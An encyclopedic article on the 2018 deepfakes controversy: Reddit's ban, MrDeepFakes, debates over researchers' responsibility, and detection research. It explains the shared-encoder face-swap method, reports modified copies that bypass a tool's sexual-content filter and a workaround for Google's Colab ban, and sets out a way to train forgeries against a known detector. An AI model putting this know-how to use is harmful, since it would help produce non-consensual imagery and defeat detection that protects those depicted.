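# r/MachineLearning and the deepfakes controversy of 2018

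## What were deepfakes, and why did Reddit ban the forum that spread them?

A deepfake is an image, video or recording of a person altered or made with deep learning, which is machine learning that trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples. The word comes from the username of a Reddit user who, in late 2017, began posting pornographic videos in which a neural network had put the faces of famous women onto the bodies of performers. In 2018 the word almost always meant a face-swapped video. Synthetic media is a broader term for any images, video, sound or text generated or altered with machine learning.

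Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, run by volunteer users. One of them, r/deepfakes, grew up around the face-swapped videos and had about 90,000 members when Reddit closed it on 7 February 2018. Many of the people who develop such methods discussed their work on another subreddit, r/MachineLearning. The maker of the videos was not a researcher, but he had built his program on tools that researchers and companies released for free. The affair therefore raised the problem of dual-use research, which can be used for both good and harm. It also concerned the field's publication norms, its shared expectations about what to publish, in what detail, and with what code, data or models.

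r/MachineLearning was a place for papers, code and news. Analytics India Magazine described it in 2019 as a forum for research-minded enthusiasts, who were encouraged to share papers and theses. The forum's sidebar survives on an archived copy of a later post, Rybolos's *ruDALL-E model is open-source*, and lists the question-and-answer sessions that well-known researchers had held there. Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton all took questions in 2014, OpenAI's team did so in January 2016, and Google Brain and DeepMind's AlphaGo group followed in the autumn of 2017. The team behind the poker program Libratus appeared on 18 December 2017, a week after the press discovered deepfakes. The moderators kept the subject narrow by sending beginners and career questions to other subreddits, at least by January 2022, when the copy dates from. Researchers outside Reddit paid some attention to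 what its users thought: Ruder, in *2017 Year in Review*, pointed newsletter readers to a Reddit poll on the year's best machine learning papers, blogs and courses. The forum's size at the time is harder to pin down. A third-party directory, The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning*, gives yearly figures that make sense only as members gained, and on that reading the forum had a little under 200,000 members at the start of 2018.

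### How the face swap worked

The program used an autoencoder, a neural network in which an encoder, $E$, compresses an input into a short code and a decoder, $D$, rebuilds the input from that code. For a photograph $x$ of a face, training adjusts both parts until $D(E(x))$ looks as much like $x$ as possible. The code holds far fewer numbers than the photograph has pixels, so the network cannot copy the picture and has to learn regularities, such as where eyebrows sit and how a mouth changes shape when it opens.

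An ordinary autoencoder only gives back the face that went in. The face swap used one encoder with two decoders, as KDnuggets' *Exploring DeepFakes* (2018), an article by the engineer Gaurav Oberoi, explains. Decoder $D_A$ practises only on pictures of person A, and $D_B$ only on pictures of person B, while the encoder handles both. The program also warps each training picture slightly and makes the network recover the original. If $\tilde{x}$ stands for the warped copy of $x$, training aims at

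$$D_A(E(\tilde{x}_A)) \approx x_A \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_B(E(\tilde{x}_B)) \approx x_B.$$

Once both hold, the swap consists of sending a picture of A to the wrong decoder:

$$D_B(E(x_A)).$$

The output shows B's face with A's expression and head position. In the videos on Reddit, A was the performer in the original footage and B was the celebrity.

The method requires both people to share one encoder. Zucconi, in *Understanding the Technology Behind DeepFakes*, points out that two autoencoders trained separately would be incompatible, because each would learn its own features. The tenth number in one code might represent the tilt of the head and the tenth number in the other the width of the jaw, so a decoder trained on one code could not interpret the other. A single encoder has to describe both faces in the same terms, and what two faces share is mostly pose and expression. The code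 need not include B's particular features, since $D_B$ only reconstructs B. The Reddit user gave a rougher explanation to the journalist Samantha Cole, who reported it in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked* (2017). He said that the network treats a stranger's face as another distorted picture of the face it was trained on, and tries to correct it. The method is not specific to faces. Zucconi used it to turn apples into kiwis, though he doubted that it would turn a face into a fruit, because the two have too little in common for one encoder to learn.

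An autoencoder used this way is a generative model, one that produces new images, video, sound or text, and by 2017 anyone could build one with free tools. The user told Cole that he had used Keras and Google's TensorFlow, general-purpose libraries for building neural networks, and had gathered faces from image searches, stock photographs and YouTube. The AI researcher Alex Champandard told her that a decent consumer graphics card could do the processing in hours, and an ordinary processor in days. Oberoi's own trial took longer, with roughly 72 hours of training on one gaming card to swap two late-night television hosts, Jimmy Fallon and John Oliver, using about 15,000 pictures of each. At rental prices, the computing cost about $36.

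The main constraint was the supply of photographs. Oberoi estimated that the technique needed a minimum of 300 to 2,000 pictures of the target, and they had to match the angles and lighting of the footage. His model drew Oliver badly in profile because few of its training pictures showed him from the side. Each pair of people also needed its own model. This largely explains why the early targets were actresses and singers, who had hours of film of their faces online. Oberoi concluded that the technique could not yet swap just anyone's face. Cole was less reassured, and noted that people had uploaded 24 billion selfies to Google Photos in a single year.

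The program certainly relied on free libraries, but the only evidence that it drew on a specific paper is a Reddit comment. In it, the program's author likened his algorithm to one from researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia, which could turn video of a summer scene into a winter one. The Nvidia researchers declined to discuss this use of their algorithm with Cole. Three months later, Oberoi noted that the author had released his code without saying which academic paper, if any, the design was based on.

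### From the first posts to the ban

Sources disagree about when r/deepfakes opened and who opened it. In a timeline from Journalism Design, the user "deepfakes" created the forum on 2 November 2017. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025), a review of 826 papers, also dates it to November. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) treats December as its first month of activity. The oldest thread recovered for that study is from 14 December, but the archive it used has gaps, so there may have been earlier threads. According to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), the user was posting to r/CelebFakes, an older forum for doctored photographs of celebrities, when Vice's technology site Motherboard came across him in December, and his fans set up r/deepfakes in the following weeks. Most of these dates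 would fit if the forum opened in November and stayed nearly empty until the press arrived.

Motherboard published Cole's article on 11 December 2017. Its main example was a video with the face of the actor Gal Gadot. Cole wrote that a box sometimes showed around the face and that the mouth did not quite follow the words, and she thought the video would fool nobody who looked closely. The pornographic performers she interviewed still objected to it. Grace Evangeline said that such a video takes away the celebrity's consent, and Alia Janine, a retired performer, considered it disrespectful to the performers in the original film as well as to the actresses. When Cole asked "deepfakes" about the ethics, he replied that nobody can prevent a technology from being misused and that he saw no harm in more ordinary people taking up machine learning.

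Making a deepfake required some programming until January 2018, when FakeApp, a free Windows program written by a second Reddit user, put the same method behind a desktop interface. Journalism Design dates its announcement to 8 January, and DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018) also puts it early in the month. Later that year, Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018) placed it nearer the middle. Hern's *Reddit bans 'deepfakes' face-swap porn community* (2018) attributed the forum's rapid growth to FakeApp. Some of the new arrivals had no interest in pornography. A user called derpfakes put Nicolas Cage's face on Harrison Ford and Amy Adams, and one of those clips drew more than 2,000 upvotes.

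Other companies acted before Reddit did. The chat service Discord closed a deepfakes group on Friday 26 January, after the news site Business Insider asked about it. About 150 people had been logged in earlier that day, according to Sophos News' *Deepfakes AI celebrity porn channel shut down by Discord*. The group's rules barred deepfakes of children and "amateurs" but allowed those of celebrities. Gfycat, which hosted many of the short clips that r/deepfakes members linked to, began deleting them on 31 January. Twitter and Pornhub had also announced bans by the time Reddit acted.

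Reddit closed r/deepfakes on 7 February at about 1 p.m. New York time. Press reports of its size vary. Vice reported that it was approaching 90,000 subscribers, The Week's *Deepfakes* cited a BBC figure of more than 91,000, and Hern's article gives both "approaching 90,000" and "nearly 100,000". Even by the lowest figure, the forum had gained nearly as many members in about three months as r/MachineLearning seems to have gained in all of 2017.

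Reddit said it banned the forum for involuntary pornography. On the same day, it split an existing rule in two, one for sexual content involving minors and one for involuntary pornography, and broadened the second to cover "depictions that have been faked". The new rule also forbade people to post innocent pictures of someone in order to fake explicit ones, or to use them to ask for pornography with a lookalike. Because this covered the images used to make deepfakes, Reddit closed r/facesets, a week-old forum where users traded collections of face images. Some members had expected to be safe because Reddit only carried links to videos hosted elsewhere, but the rule did not distinguish between linking and hosting.

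The rule also did not mention neural networks. Reddit used it the same day to close r/CelebFakes and r/YouTubeFakes, whose members had for years used Photoshop to paste famous faces onto naked bodies. Reddit still allowed other uses of the deepfake technique, and left up r/SFWdeepfakes, for non-pornographic swaps, and r/FakeApp, where people helped each other with the software.

The closure of the Photoshop forums also suggests why the ban came when it did. Reddit had tolerated those forums for years, then acted within two weeks of Discord's move, while the story was widely covered in the news. One user quoted by DW thought Reddit was obviously responding to the attention, not to its own morals, and wished the company would say so. Something similar had happened after celebrities' nude photographs were stolen in 2014. Reddit closed the forum that was sharing them, but changed its policy only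 in 2015, to let anyone ask for such images to be removed.

### What the ban did to the community

Eight days after the ban, a replacement forum was running on MrDeepFakes, a site that mainly hosted non-consensual pornographic deepfakes. Timmerman and colleagues date the forum's oldest post to 15 February 2018. They compared 1,256 archived threads from r/deepfakes, posted up to the day of the ban, with about 5,200 threads posted on the new forum up to August 2021. Technical threads about errors, hardware or training were the most common kind in both communities, making up 49% of threads on r/deepfakes and 42% on the new forum. Only 27 of the r/deepfakes threads discussed the ethics of deepfakes, but they drew an average of 31 comments each, more than threads on any other topic the researchers singled out.

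From the start of 2020 to August 2021, the new forum averaged 724.5 posts a month. That is about 9.5% of the activity on r/deepfakes at its peak in January 2018, which implies roughly 7,600 posts that month. The ban may explain only part of this drop, because January 2018 was the month of FakeApp and heavy press coverage, and interest might well have fallen anyway. Still, members of the successor site complained in 2018 that the wave of removals had cost the community many of its people. Post counts are also a poor measure of harm, since most visitors to such a site come to watch. NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) cites academic research that found about 43,000 sexual deepfakes of 3,800 people on MrDeepFakes by November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. Celebrity women made up 95.3% of the targets. The rest included hundreds of private individuals, although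 the site claimed to forbid this, so the protection that Oberoi had seen in the need for hundreds of photographs did not last.

People also bought and sold deepfakes on the successor site. Of the 742 threads in its request sections, 98.5% asked for pornography, which Timmerman and colleagues class as non-consensual, and well over half offered to pay. They had found only 14 requests for paid commissions in two months on r/deepfakes, while the new site's paid section had 70 threads in August 2021 alone. The volume of trade is unknown because buyers and sellers settled terms in private messages.

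Timmerman and colleagues argue against blanket removal because Reddit removed the technical help along with the pornography, and both re-formed on MrDeepFakes, where newcomers who wanted to learn visual effects would also find a market for fake pornography. They sampled 30 YouTube tutorials and found that more than half linked to software whose project pages recommended MrDeepFakes as the place to get help. The argument is plausible as an account of how the site recruited, but weaker as a criticism of Reddit, which had left r/SFWdeepfakes and r/FakeApp open. Timmerman and colleagues concede that much of the technical talk on MrDeepFakes would have been acceptable on r/SFWdeepfakes, and they leave it to later research to find out why people preferred the pornographic site. Part of the reason may be that members expected mainstream platforms to shut down any deepfake community eventually, pornographic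 or not, as Timmerman and colleagues found in the forum's discussions.

MrDeepFakes shut down in early May 2025 after seven years. According to a notice on its front page, a "critical service provider" had permanently cut it off, it had lost data and it would not return. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* confirmed that the videos and the forum were offline, but could not establish which provider had withdrawn or why. The closure came a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing intimate deepfakes, but NPR reported no link between the two.

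Deepfake pornography continued to be sold on other sites. In September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized the domains of 12 sites selling AI-generated pornography of about 1,200 real people (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The investigation began when a woman complained that she had found images of herself (Lane, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, 2026). The District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, had not yet charged anyone and acknowledged that many more such sites were still running. He said that the companies hosting the material looked like a good place to start.

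## How did r/MachineLearning and other researchers respond, and whom did they hold responsible?

There is little public record of how r/MachineLearning responded to deepfakes, and it is unclear how much its members discussed them. Most of the journalists and academics who wrote about the affair quoted people who made or used face-swapping software, or researchers speaking under their own names. The recorded opinions belong to individual programmers, researchers and writers, and it would be a mistake to attribute them to the forum.

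Studies of Reddit as a whole cannot fill this gap, because the people who discuss deepfakes there include many who enjoy or make them, and so are a poor guide to what machine learning researchers thought. *Are Deepfakes Concerning?* (Gamage, Ghasiya and colleagues, 2022) examined 6,638 posts and 86,425 comments about deepfakes from 2018 to 2021, using a statistical method that groups texts into themes by vocabulary, as well as coding by hand. On the whole, the conversation favoured deepfakes. Users shared videos, helped each other make them and built up a market, and their worries were mostly about how believable the fakes were and how platforms moderated them. *From Laughter to Concern* (Nagaraj and Kiran, 2024) later studied deepfake conversations, also across the whole site.

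### Blaming the user

The programmer who made FakeApp told Kevin Roose of the New York Times in March 2018 that, after a lot of thought, he had decided it was wrong to condemn the technology itself, since it had many purposes, good and bad. On that view, whoever makes a pornographic deepfake is to blame for it. Quinn and Colaner, in *Deepfakes and the Value-Neutrality Thesis* (2020), treat his remark as an example of the common belief that a technology has no moral character until somebody uses it.

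Quinn and Colaner reject the belief that all technologies are neutral because it would excuse designers from thinking about misuse, and they believe a safe future with AI depends on designers doing so constantly. They also reject the narrower claim that some technologies are neutral and that face-swapping is one of them. For that to be true, they argue, the possible benefits would have to be at least comparable to the possible harms, and they think the harms of deepfakes far outweigh the benefits, which lie mainly in entertainment. They conclude that the creators of FakeApp and two similar programs, Faceswap and DeepFaceLab, are morally responsible for the harm deepfakes do.

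Neither argument is conclusive. The reply to the broad version shows that it would be dangerous for designers to believe it, not that it is false. The reply to the narrow version depends on comparing harms and benefits, but Quinn and Colaner assert the result without making the comparison. They also describe deepfakes as essentially deceitful, which fits a faked political speech better than a clip of Nicolas Cage as Amy Adams. Their test is still useful because it distinguishes between tools. TensorFlow, the Google library that the first face-swapping program used, would pass easily because it has so many other uses, while a desktop program that only swaps faces would have much more difficulty. Quinn and Colaner blame only the makers of face-swapping programs and do not mention the researchers whose methods those programs used.

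Some people who work on such programs share the FakeApp author's view. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven developers, moderators and users of a deepfake program, which they do not name. The program was open source, so anyone could read, copy and change its code. Its first leader had copied the original face-swapping code from Reddit to GitHub, a site for sharing and developing software. All eleven interviewees were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, with a median of seven years' experience in programming and two in AI.

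Several interviewees thought the user was responsible for the ethics of a deepfake. One said that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting, and others made the same point about Photoshop. But another interviewee said that people who want to make pornography care mostly about the result and have little interest in how the software works. A built-in restriction would therefore stop many of them, even if a very good programmer could remove it.

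The project's leaders had discussed such restrictions, including a filter to block pornographic images and a watermark to identify the output as fake. They decided against them, partly because of the code's licence. It protected what the free software movement calls Freedom 0, the right to run a program for any purpose. It also allowed users to change the code, so anyone could delete a filter. One leader also feared that users would move to an unrestricted copy of the program, run by people who had no ethical guidelines and did not moderate their forums. Another lamented that the licence gave the team no control over how people used the software, although he had helped to choose it.

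The leaders could control whom they helped, and they banned people who asked for advice on making pornography. One called refusing support the best they could do. But a leader told Widder and colleagues that crash reports sometimes revealed pornographic uses of the program, and that he tried not to look because he needed the reports to improve it.

Drawing on these interviews, Widder and colleagues distinguish harms of implementation from harms of use. An implementation harm comes from a fault in the code or data, and programmers can fix it without changing what the software is for. One interviewee recalled a closed-source face-swapping app in which somebody had hidden a program that used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. If the code had been open, other programmers could have found the miner and removed it. A use harm occurs when the software works as intended. Fixing bugs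 doesn't help a woman whose face appears in a pornographic video, and better code makes the video more convincing. Open source makes faults easier to find, but it also gives everyone the working program without revealing how they use it.

Widder and colleagues describe these harms as two ends of a continuum, because a tool's design makes some uses easier than others. FakeApp had shown this by changing only the interface. Their argument seems a better answer to the paint analogy than Quinn and Colaner's, since it does not require adding up all the benefits and harms of deepfakes. The eleven interviewees are probably more scrupulous than most deepfake developers, because Widder and colleagues chose the project for its public stand on ethics and recruited through its leaders.

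### Was it too late to withhold anything?

Others accepted that people would misuse face-swapping but thought nobody could prevent it. Gaurav Oberoi conceded in a March 2018 article for KDnuggets that bad actors would use the technology, but he thought it was too late to contain it. In The National's *This is not Barack Obama*, the author Tom Chivers argued that even if three-quarters of scientists chose to stop, the rest would carry on. Several people interviewed by Widder and colleagues said that if their own project closed, its users would find a competitor.

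This argument combines a claim that everything necessary was already public with a prediction that somebody else would supply whatever one researcher held back. The first part is only partly true. Faceswap's developers write in the introduction to their code that the technique was at first "completely ignored outside of academia". The published code was confusing and fragmentary, and using it took a lot of effort and a thorough understanding of current AI methods, until one person assembled it into a collection that ran. The developers tell this story to praise making AI accessible, but it also shows that publishing the parts was not enough to bring the technique into general use.

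Ovadya and Whittlestone, in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), distinguish data hazards from product hazards. A data hazard is research that produces detailed information or outputs, such as code or trained models, that could help someone do harm, mainly someone who already has some technical ability. A product hazard helps people with minimal skills or too little motivation to put in any work. In these terms, the code that circulated on Reddit in late 2017 was a data hazard, and FakeApp turned it into a product hazard within weeks. Saying that the method was "already out" obscures how much FakeApp widened access to it.

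MrDeepFakes, the site that replaced r/deepfakes, provides evidence that the deepfake community still needed academic research, even though the maker of the first deepfakes told Cole that he was not a professional researcher. Researchers crawled the site's public pages in October and November 2023 for *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), the study behind the viewing figures that NPR later cited. They collected 43,350 forum posts in 8,198 threads, along with details of the videos. The posts contained 936 links to GitHub, leading to 141 different code repositories. The researchers checked by hand what each repository was for and whether it had an associated academic paper.

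Sixty of the repositories were directly linked to 43 papers, and forum members had referred to this research code more than 400 times. Thirteen of the papers came from CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision, and the other 30 came from 21 venues. Six had appeared in 2023, the year of the crawl, so the community was still picking up new research within months of its publication almost six years after Reddit's ban.

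These figures show that members followed the research, but not how many pornographic videos depended on it. Some of the papers could not plausibly have carried a warning about deepfakes. The oldest, from 2001, describes a statistical way to match one picture's colours to another's.

The number of photographs needed has since fallen. Oberoi had put the minimum at several hundred in 2018, and experienced members of MrDeepFakes recommended 3,000 to 15,000 for a realistic result. But 17 of the 141 repositories held newer tools designed to work with very little data, in some cases supposedly a single picture. These tools handled complicated scenes badly. Even so, one buyer, who had apparently asked for a deepfake of their own partner, was delighted with a video made from "just a few photos". In 2018, then, there was still something left to withhold, because most of the means to fake a private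 person from a handful of photographs were not public, unlike the means to fake a film star.

The developers of DeepFaceLab, the most popular program on MrDeepFakes, argued that somebody else would have done the work anyway. They made this argument in an academic paper about their software, which they posted as a preprint in 2020 and published in a journal in 2023. They admitted that deepfakes could damage public discourse and violate people's rights over their own image, but argued that suppressing the paper would not stop development and that they had a responsibility to present the program to academics. Neither version directly discussed pornography, yet several people who wrote the preprint appear to have been active members of MrDeepFakes, with roles that included staff and administrator. Their own part in the development makes it hard to accept their argument that it was beyond anyone's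 control. GitHub disabled the program's repository in August 2024 for breaking its terms of service.

The marketplace study does support the futility argument, mainly on safeguards. Roop, a one-click face-swapping tool, came with a filter against sexual images, but forum members linked to nine modified copies, seven of which bypassed the filter. In May 2022 Google banned people from training deepfakes on Colab, a service that lets users run code on Google's computers, often for free. Members soon shared a workaround that took half an hour at most and required no programming.

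Widder and colleagues' interviewees relied on refusing to help, which also did little to stop determined users. On MrDeepFakes, 80.6% of question threads received a reply, with a median wait of 3.4 hours. The researchers conclude that denying support is not a viable way to prevent abuse, and they are probably right if the goal is to reduce the number of deepfakes. But the project leaders also refused because they did not want to spend their own time teaching people to make pornography of others, and that reason holds however much help is available elsewhere.

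Obstacles may deter some people even when there are ways around them. Users kept reporting interruptions on Colab long after the workaround appeared, and members who gave up on Colab had to buy expensive hardware or learn a less familiar service. The researchers' anecdotal impression is that such changes make deepfakes significantly more costly to produce and may turn away people with less skill or money. Some developers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed argued that restrictions were pointless because they would only delay the technology. But a delay still helps anyone who would otherwise have been targeted in the meantime.

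Chivers's argument is strongest against a single researcher who stops work alone. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that halting the technology would require agreement among open-source developers, companies and governments that do not coordinate with each other. Most researchers faced the smaller choice of whether to release code with a paper, and in what form. The marketplace study opposes silencing research, but recommends that researchers choose carefully how they distribute their work and build in safeguards where they can.

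### Publicity as a defence

Alex Champandard, the AI researcher who had told Cole how little computing power a face swap needed, also said in her first article that everyone needed to know how easy it had become to fake images and video. People who know what is possible should be harder to fool. Some of the developers in Widder and colleagues' study argued that making more deepfakes, especially satirical ones, would inoculate the public. One asked his interviewer to imagine a world in which only a few rich specialists could use Photoshop. People there would be far less likely to question a doctored photograph.

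Ovadya and Whittlestone note that this approach can create what they call an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to an idea increases the risk that someone will act on it. Their example is using a cloned voice for phishing. The history of r/deepfakes fits this, since nearly all of the forum's growth came after Cole's article. But FakeApp appeared in the same period, so it is impossible to say how much of the growth the press caused. Reporting also led several companies to act, beginning with Discord, so it is difficult to argue that silence would have served the victims better.

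The larger weakness of the inoculation argument is that inoculation only protects viewers. Research cited in the marketplace study found that people who watch deepfake pornography often know it is fake and do not care. The women in it suffer trauma, damage to their reputations and financial loss however realistic it is, so public scepticism does little to help them.

Scepticism has its own problems in politics. In January 2020 the US congressman Paul Gosar tweeted a faked photograph of Barack Obama with the Iranian president, Hassan Rouhani. When critics objected, he replied that he had never said it was real. Quinn and Colaner think the picture may have had its intended effect anyway, because political messages work mainly by reinforcing what supporters already believe. They add that the existence of deepfakes can cast doubt on true stories. In Notre Dame Magazine, Ovadya calls it "reality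 apathy" when people stop trying to find out what is true and no longer follow the news. Public warnings may therefore help people spot fakes, but they can also give them a reason to dismiss genuine recordings.

### What researchers could foresee

Two weeks after Reddit's ban, a group of AI and security experts published a 100-page report on malicious uses of AI, which VICE immediately connected to deepfakes. One of the report's four main recommendations was that researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and should contact the people affected when they can foresee a harmful application. This recommendation gives researchers more responsibility than the neutrality argument does, but it does not hold them responsible for everything others later do with their work.

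How much a researcher could have foreseen depends on the work and when it was done. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and both improve as they compete. The method later became closely associated with deepfakes, although the Reddit program of 2017 was built around an autoencoder. Notre Dame Magazine describes Goodfellow's research as innocuous to any ordinary reader, and it would be harsh to blame him for not predicting face-swapped pornography three years in advance.

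In August 2018, a team from the Technical University of Munich and Stanford presented new work on manipulating video at SIGGRAPH, the main annual conference on computer graphics, in Vancouver. VICE News reported in *“Deepfake” videos like that Gal Gadot porn are only getting more convincing* (2018) that an audience member asked how the team planned to deal with the ethical implications, and that nobody had a satisfying answer. The reporter concluded that the researchers had apparently not considered how people might misuse their technology. This is a serious charge on weak evidence, because VICE News quotes neither the question nor the reply and does not name the speakers. A poor answer at a conference does not prove that the team had never thought about the matter. But the question was fair, and researchers who worked on faces should have expected it, because deepfakes had become international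 news eight months earlier.

Patrick Flynn, who chaired the computer science and engineering department at the University of Notre Dame, was more willing to accept that his profession had played a part. At a conference to launch the university's technology ethics centre, he said the tools behind deepfakes came from the laboratories of scientists and engineers who meant well and had a general sense of appropriate use. People outside the laboratories who did not share that sense then began using them. According to Notre Dame Magazine, Flynn and several colleagues came to doubt that publishing was always right, and became more guarded about what they invented.

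Flynn's position is hard to put into practice. The magazine gives no example of a paper that he or his colleagues held back, or of a rule they used to decide. The 2001 paper on colour matching also shows that researchers trying to foresee misuse would miss much of what deepfake makers eventually found useful. Foresight would work better for research whose whole purpose is to put one person's face or expressions onto another, where the misuse is only a small step from the demonstration. Flynn was meanwhile working with DARPA, the US military's research agency, on a system to identify deepfakes automatically.

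## Could detection research solve the problem?

Flynn's project was one of many attempts to build a detector, a program that estimates whether an image or video is fake. Building detectors let researchers act against deepfakes without deciding which of their own methods to keep private. In 2018 several teams published detectors with impressive scores, but most of these detectors exploited a particular flaw in the face swaps of the time.

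### How the detectors of 2018 worked

Li, Chang and Lyu's *In Ictu Oculi* (2018) describes a way to detect deepfakes by counting blinks. A healthy adult blinks every two to ten seconds, but they estimate that a photograph has only about a 7.5% chance of catching a blink, and people rarely post the pictures that do. A network trained on photographs from the internet therefore has few examples of closed eyes to learn from. Their program finds the face in each frame, moves it to a standard position, cuts out the eyes and estimates whether they are open or closed. It also takes earlier frames into account, since an eye that has just reopened will probably stay open for a moment.

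Li and colleagues ran the program on 49 real interview and presentation clips and on 49 deepfakes made from them. It detected 34.1 blinks a minute in the real clips and 3.4 in the fakes. They also reported an AUC of 0.99 for distinguishing closed eyes from open ones, which doesn't measure how well the program distinguishes fake videos from real ones. AUC is the probability that a program ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect. They observed that every fake fell below 10 blinks a minute, which they took as a normal human rate. But the clips averaged ten seconds, and a real person who blinked once in ten seconds, which is within the normal range they give, would also have fallen below that rate.

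Afchar, Nozick and colleagues (2018), in *MesoNet*, used texture to detect deepfakes. Video compression destroys much of the faint noise that forensic experts look for in photographs, and people are bad at spotting fake faces by eye, so the team worked at an intermediate level of detail, which they called mesoscopic. In the version they describe, the autoencoder that produces the fake face compresses a picture of 12,288 numbers into 1,024, so the rebuilt face loses fine detail and looks a little blurred. In their trained detection network, some units responded to sharply drawn eyes, noses and mouths and counted towards a verdict of "real", while others responded to a detailed background around a smooth face and counted towards "fake".

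No collection of deepfakes existed yet, so Afchar and colleagues downloaded 175 of them and added real faces from other online sources. The better of their two networks correctly classified 91.7% of single frames, and 98.4% of videos when they averaged its predictions over many frames. The network was small enough to train in a few hours on an ordinary computer.

Güera and Delp, at Purdue University, looked for inconsistency between frames. The face-swapping program generated each frame separately, so the face could flicker in ways that a filmed face does not. They used one network to summarise each frame and another, with a memory, to classify the sequence. *A Review of Web Infodemic Analysis and Detection Trends across Multi-modalities* (2021) says the method could work on clips as short as two seconds, and the survey *DeepFakes and Beyond* (2020) gives its accuracy as 97.1%. *A Review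 of Deep Learning-based Approaches for Deepfake Content Detection* (2022) describes the data as 300 deepfakes from video-hosting sites and 300 clips from a collection of scenes from famous films. Because the real and fake videos came from different kinds of source, part of the accuracy could have come from distinguishing films from web video.

The FaceForensics project trained detectors on many examples instead of looking for one known flaw. Its first collection, from 2018, held more than a thousand videos altered with Face2Face, a computer graphics program that transfers one person's expressions to another person's face. For *FaceForensics++* (2019), Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues altered 1,000 YouTube videos with three methods, including deepfakes. Justus Thies, a member of the team, had also led the work on Face2Face. Their best detector was XceptionNet, a network already trained to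 recognise objects in photographs, which they retrained on cropped faces. It correctly classified 99.4% of uncompressed images, 97.5% of lightly compressed ones and 85.5% of heavily compressed ones. On the same task, 143 people, mostly computer science students, were right about 72% of uncompressed images and 61% of heavily compressed ones.

Rössler and colleagues then tested XceptionNet on 700 challenging images picked from new videos, which they had resized and compressed in undisclosed ways. Its accuracy fell to 78.3%, although it had trained on the same forgery methods.

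### Why a published cue stops working

A forger who knows what a detector looks for can often remove it. Li and colleagues acknowledged that skilled forgers could produce realistic blinking with more training data, better models or editing afterwards. The simplest way is to add pictures of the person with closed eyes to the training data. Forgers could also reduce blur and flicker. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that a simple sharpening filter greatly improved the look of faces in face swaps made at Facebook, with almost no extra effort. Aligning the faces consistently also reduced jitter, which the paper describes as a usual giveaway of a deepfake.

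A forger does not even need to understand the cue if he has a copy of the detector. Suppose that the detector, $f$, gives an image a score from 0 for real to 1 for fake. The forger can then train the face swap's encoder $E$ and decoder $D$ not only to rebuild the original face, $x$, but also to satisfy the detector, by minimising

$$\text{error}\big(D(E(\tilde{x})),\, x\big) + \lambda\, f\big(D(E(\tilde{x}))\big),$$

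where $\tilde{x}$ is the warped training picture and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the detector's verdict gets. The second term penalises anything that makes the detector suspicious, whether or not a human could name it. Generative adversarial networks work on a similar principle. Afchar and colleagues had put MesoNet's code online, so anyone could try this with it. Keeping a detector secret would make the attack harder, but it would also prevent other researchers from checking whether the detector works.

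### DARPA and the Deepfake Detection Challenge

DARPA was funding media forensics through its MediFor programme before deepfakes existed. *Journal Papers*, Purdue University's list of its MediFor publications, includes work from December 2016. Those early papers dealt with problems such as detecting repeated JPEG compression and matching stabilised video to the camera that shot it. Güera is also on the list, and Rössler and colleagues acknowledge DARPA's sponsorship.

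The largest test of detectors in this period came from industry. In September 2019, Facebook, Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and several universities announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge, with $1 million in prizes. The competition ran from December 2019 to March 2020. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models.

Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors who had agreed to let it alter their faces. Earlier collections, including FaceForensics++, had used videos of people who never gave such permission. The finished dataset used 960 of the actors and contained 128,154 clips, of which 104,500 were fake. Facebook scored entrants' models on 4,000 of these clips for a public leaderboard. It chose the winners using 10,000 undisclosed clips, half from the same dataset and half from the internet.

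The best accuracy on the public test was 82.56%, while the winner on the hidden test, Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18%. These scores came from different models. Seferbekov's model had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the model that finished second had ranked 37th. None of the top entries used traditional forensic techniques such as sensor noise analysis.

The official ranking used log loss, which reflects how confident a model is in its answers. If a model gives probability $p$ to the correct answer for a video, its loss on that video is $-\ln p$, and its score is the average over all videos. Lower scores are better, and a model that answers "50%" every time scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Seferbekov's model scored 0.198 on hidden clips made by Facebook but 0.661 on clips from the internet, where its probabilities were hardly more useful than answering "50%" every time. Dolhansky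 and colleagues were more hopeful. They pointed out that the best models still reached an AUC of 0.734 on the internet clips, well above guessing, and concluded that training on their dataset carried over to real deepfakes. The effect was still far too weak for anyone to rely on a model's verdict about a single video.

### How detectors do on fakes in circulation

Detectors have improved since 2020, but so have the fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. People had flagged the material as suspicious during 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used at first mainly by journalists and fact-checkers. Seven people labelled the material by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of manipulation.

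Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source video detectors that had AUCs of 0.96, 0.95 and 0.87 on the data their developers had used. On the 2024 material, these fell to 0.63, 0.51 and 0.50. Retraining on part of this material raised the best of the three to 75% accuracy on the rest. The best commercial video detector reached 78%, and none of the 22 commercial models for video, sound or images reached 90%. The researchers think a human analyst should reach at least 90%, because their own labellers disagreed on fewer than one item in ten.

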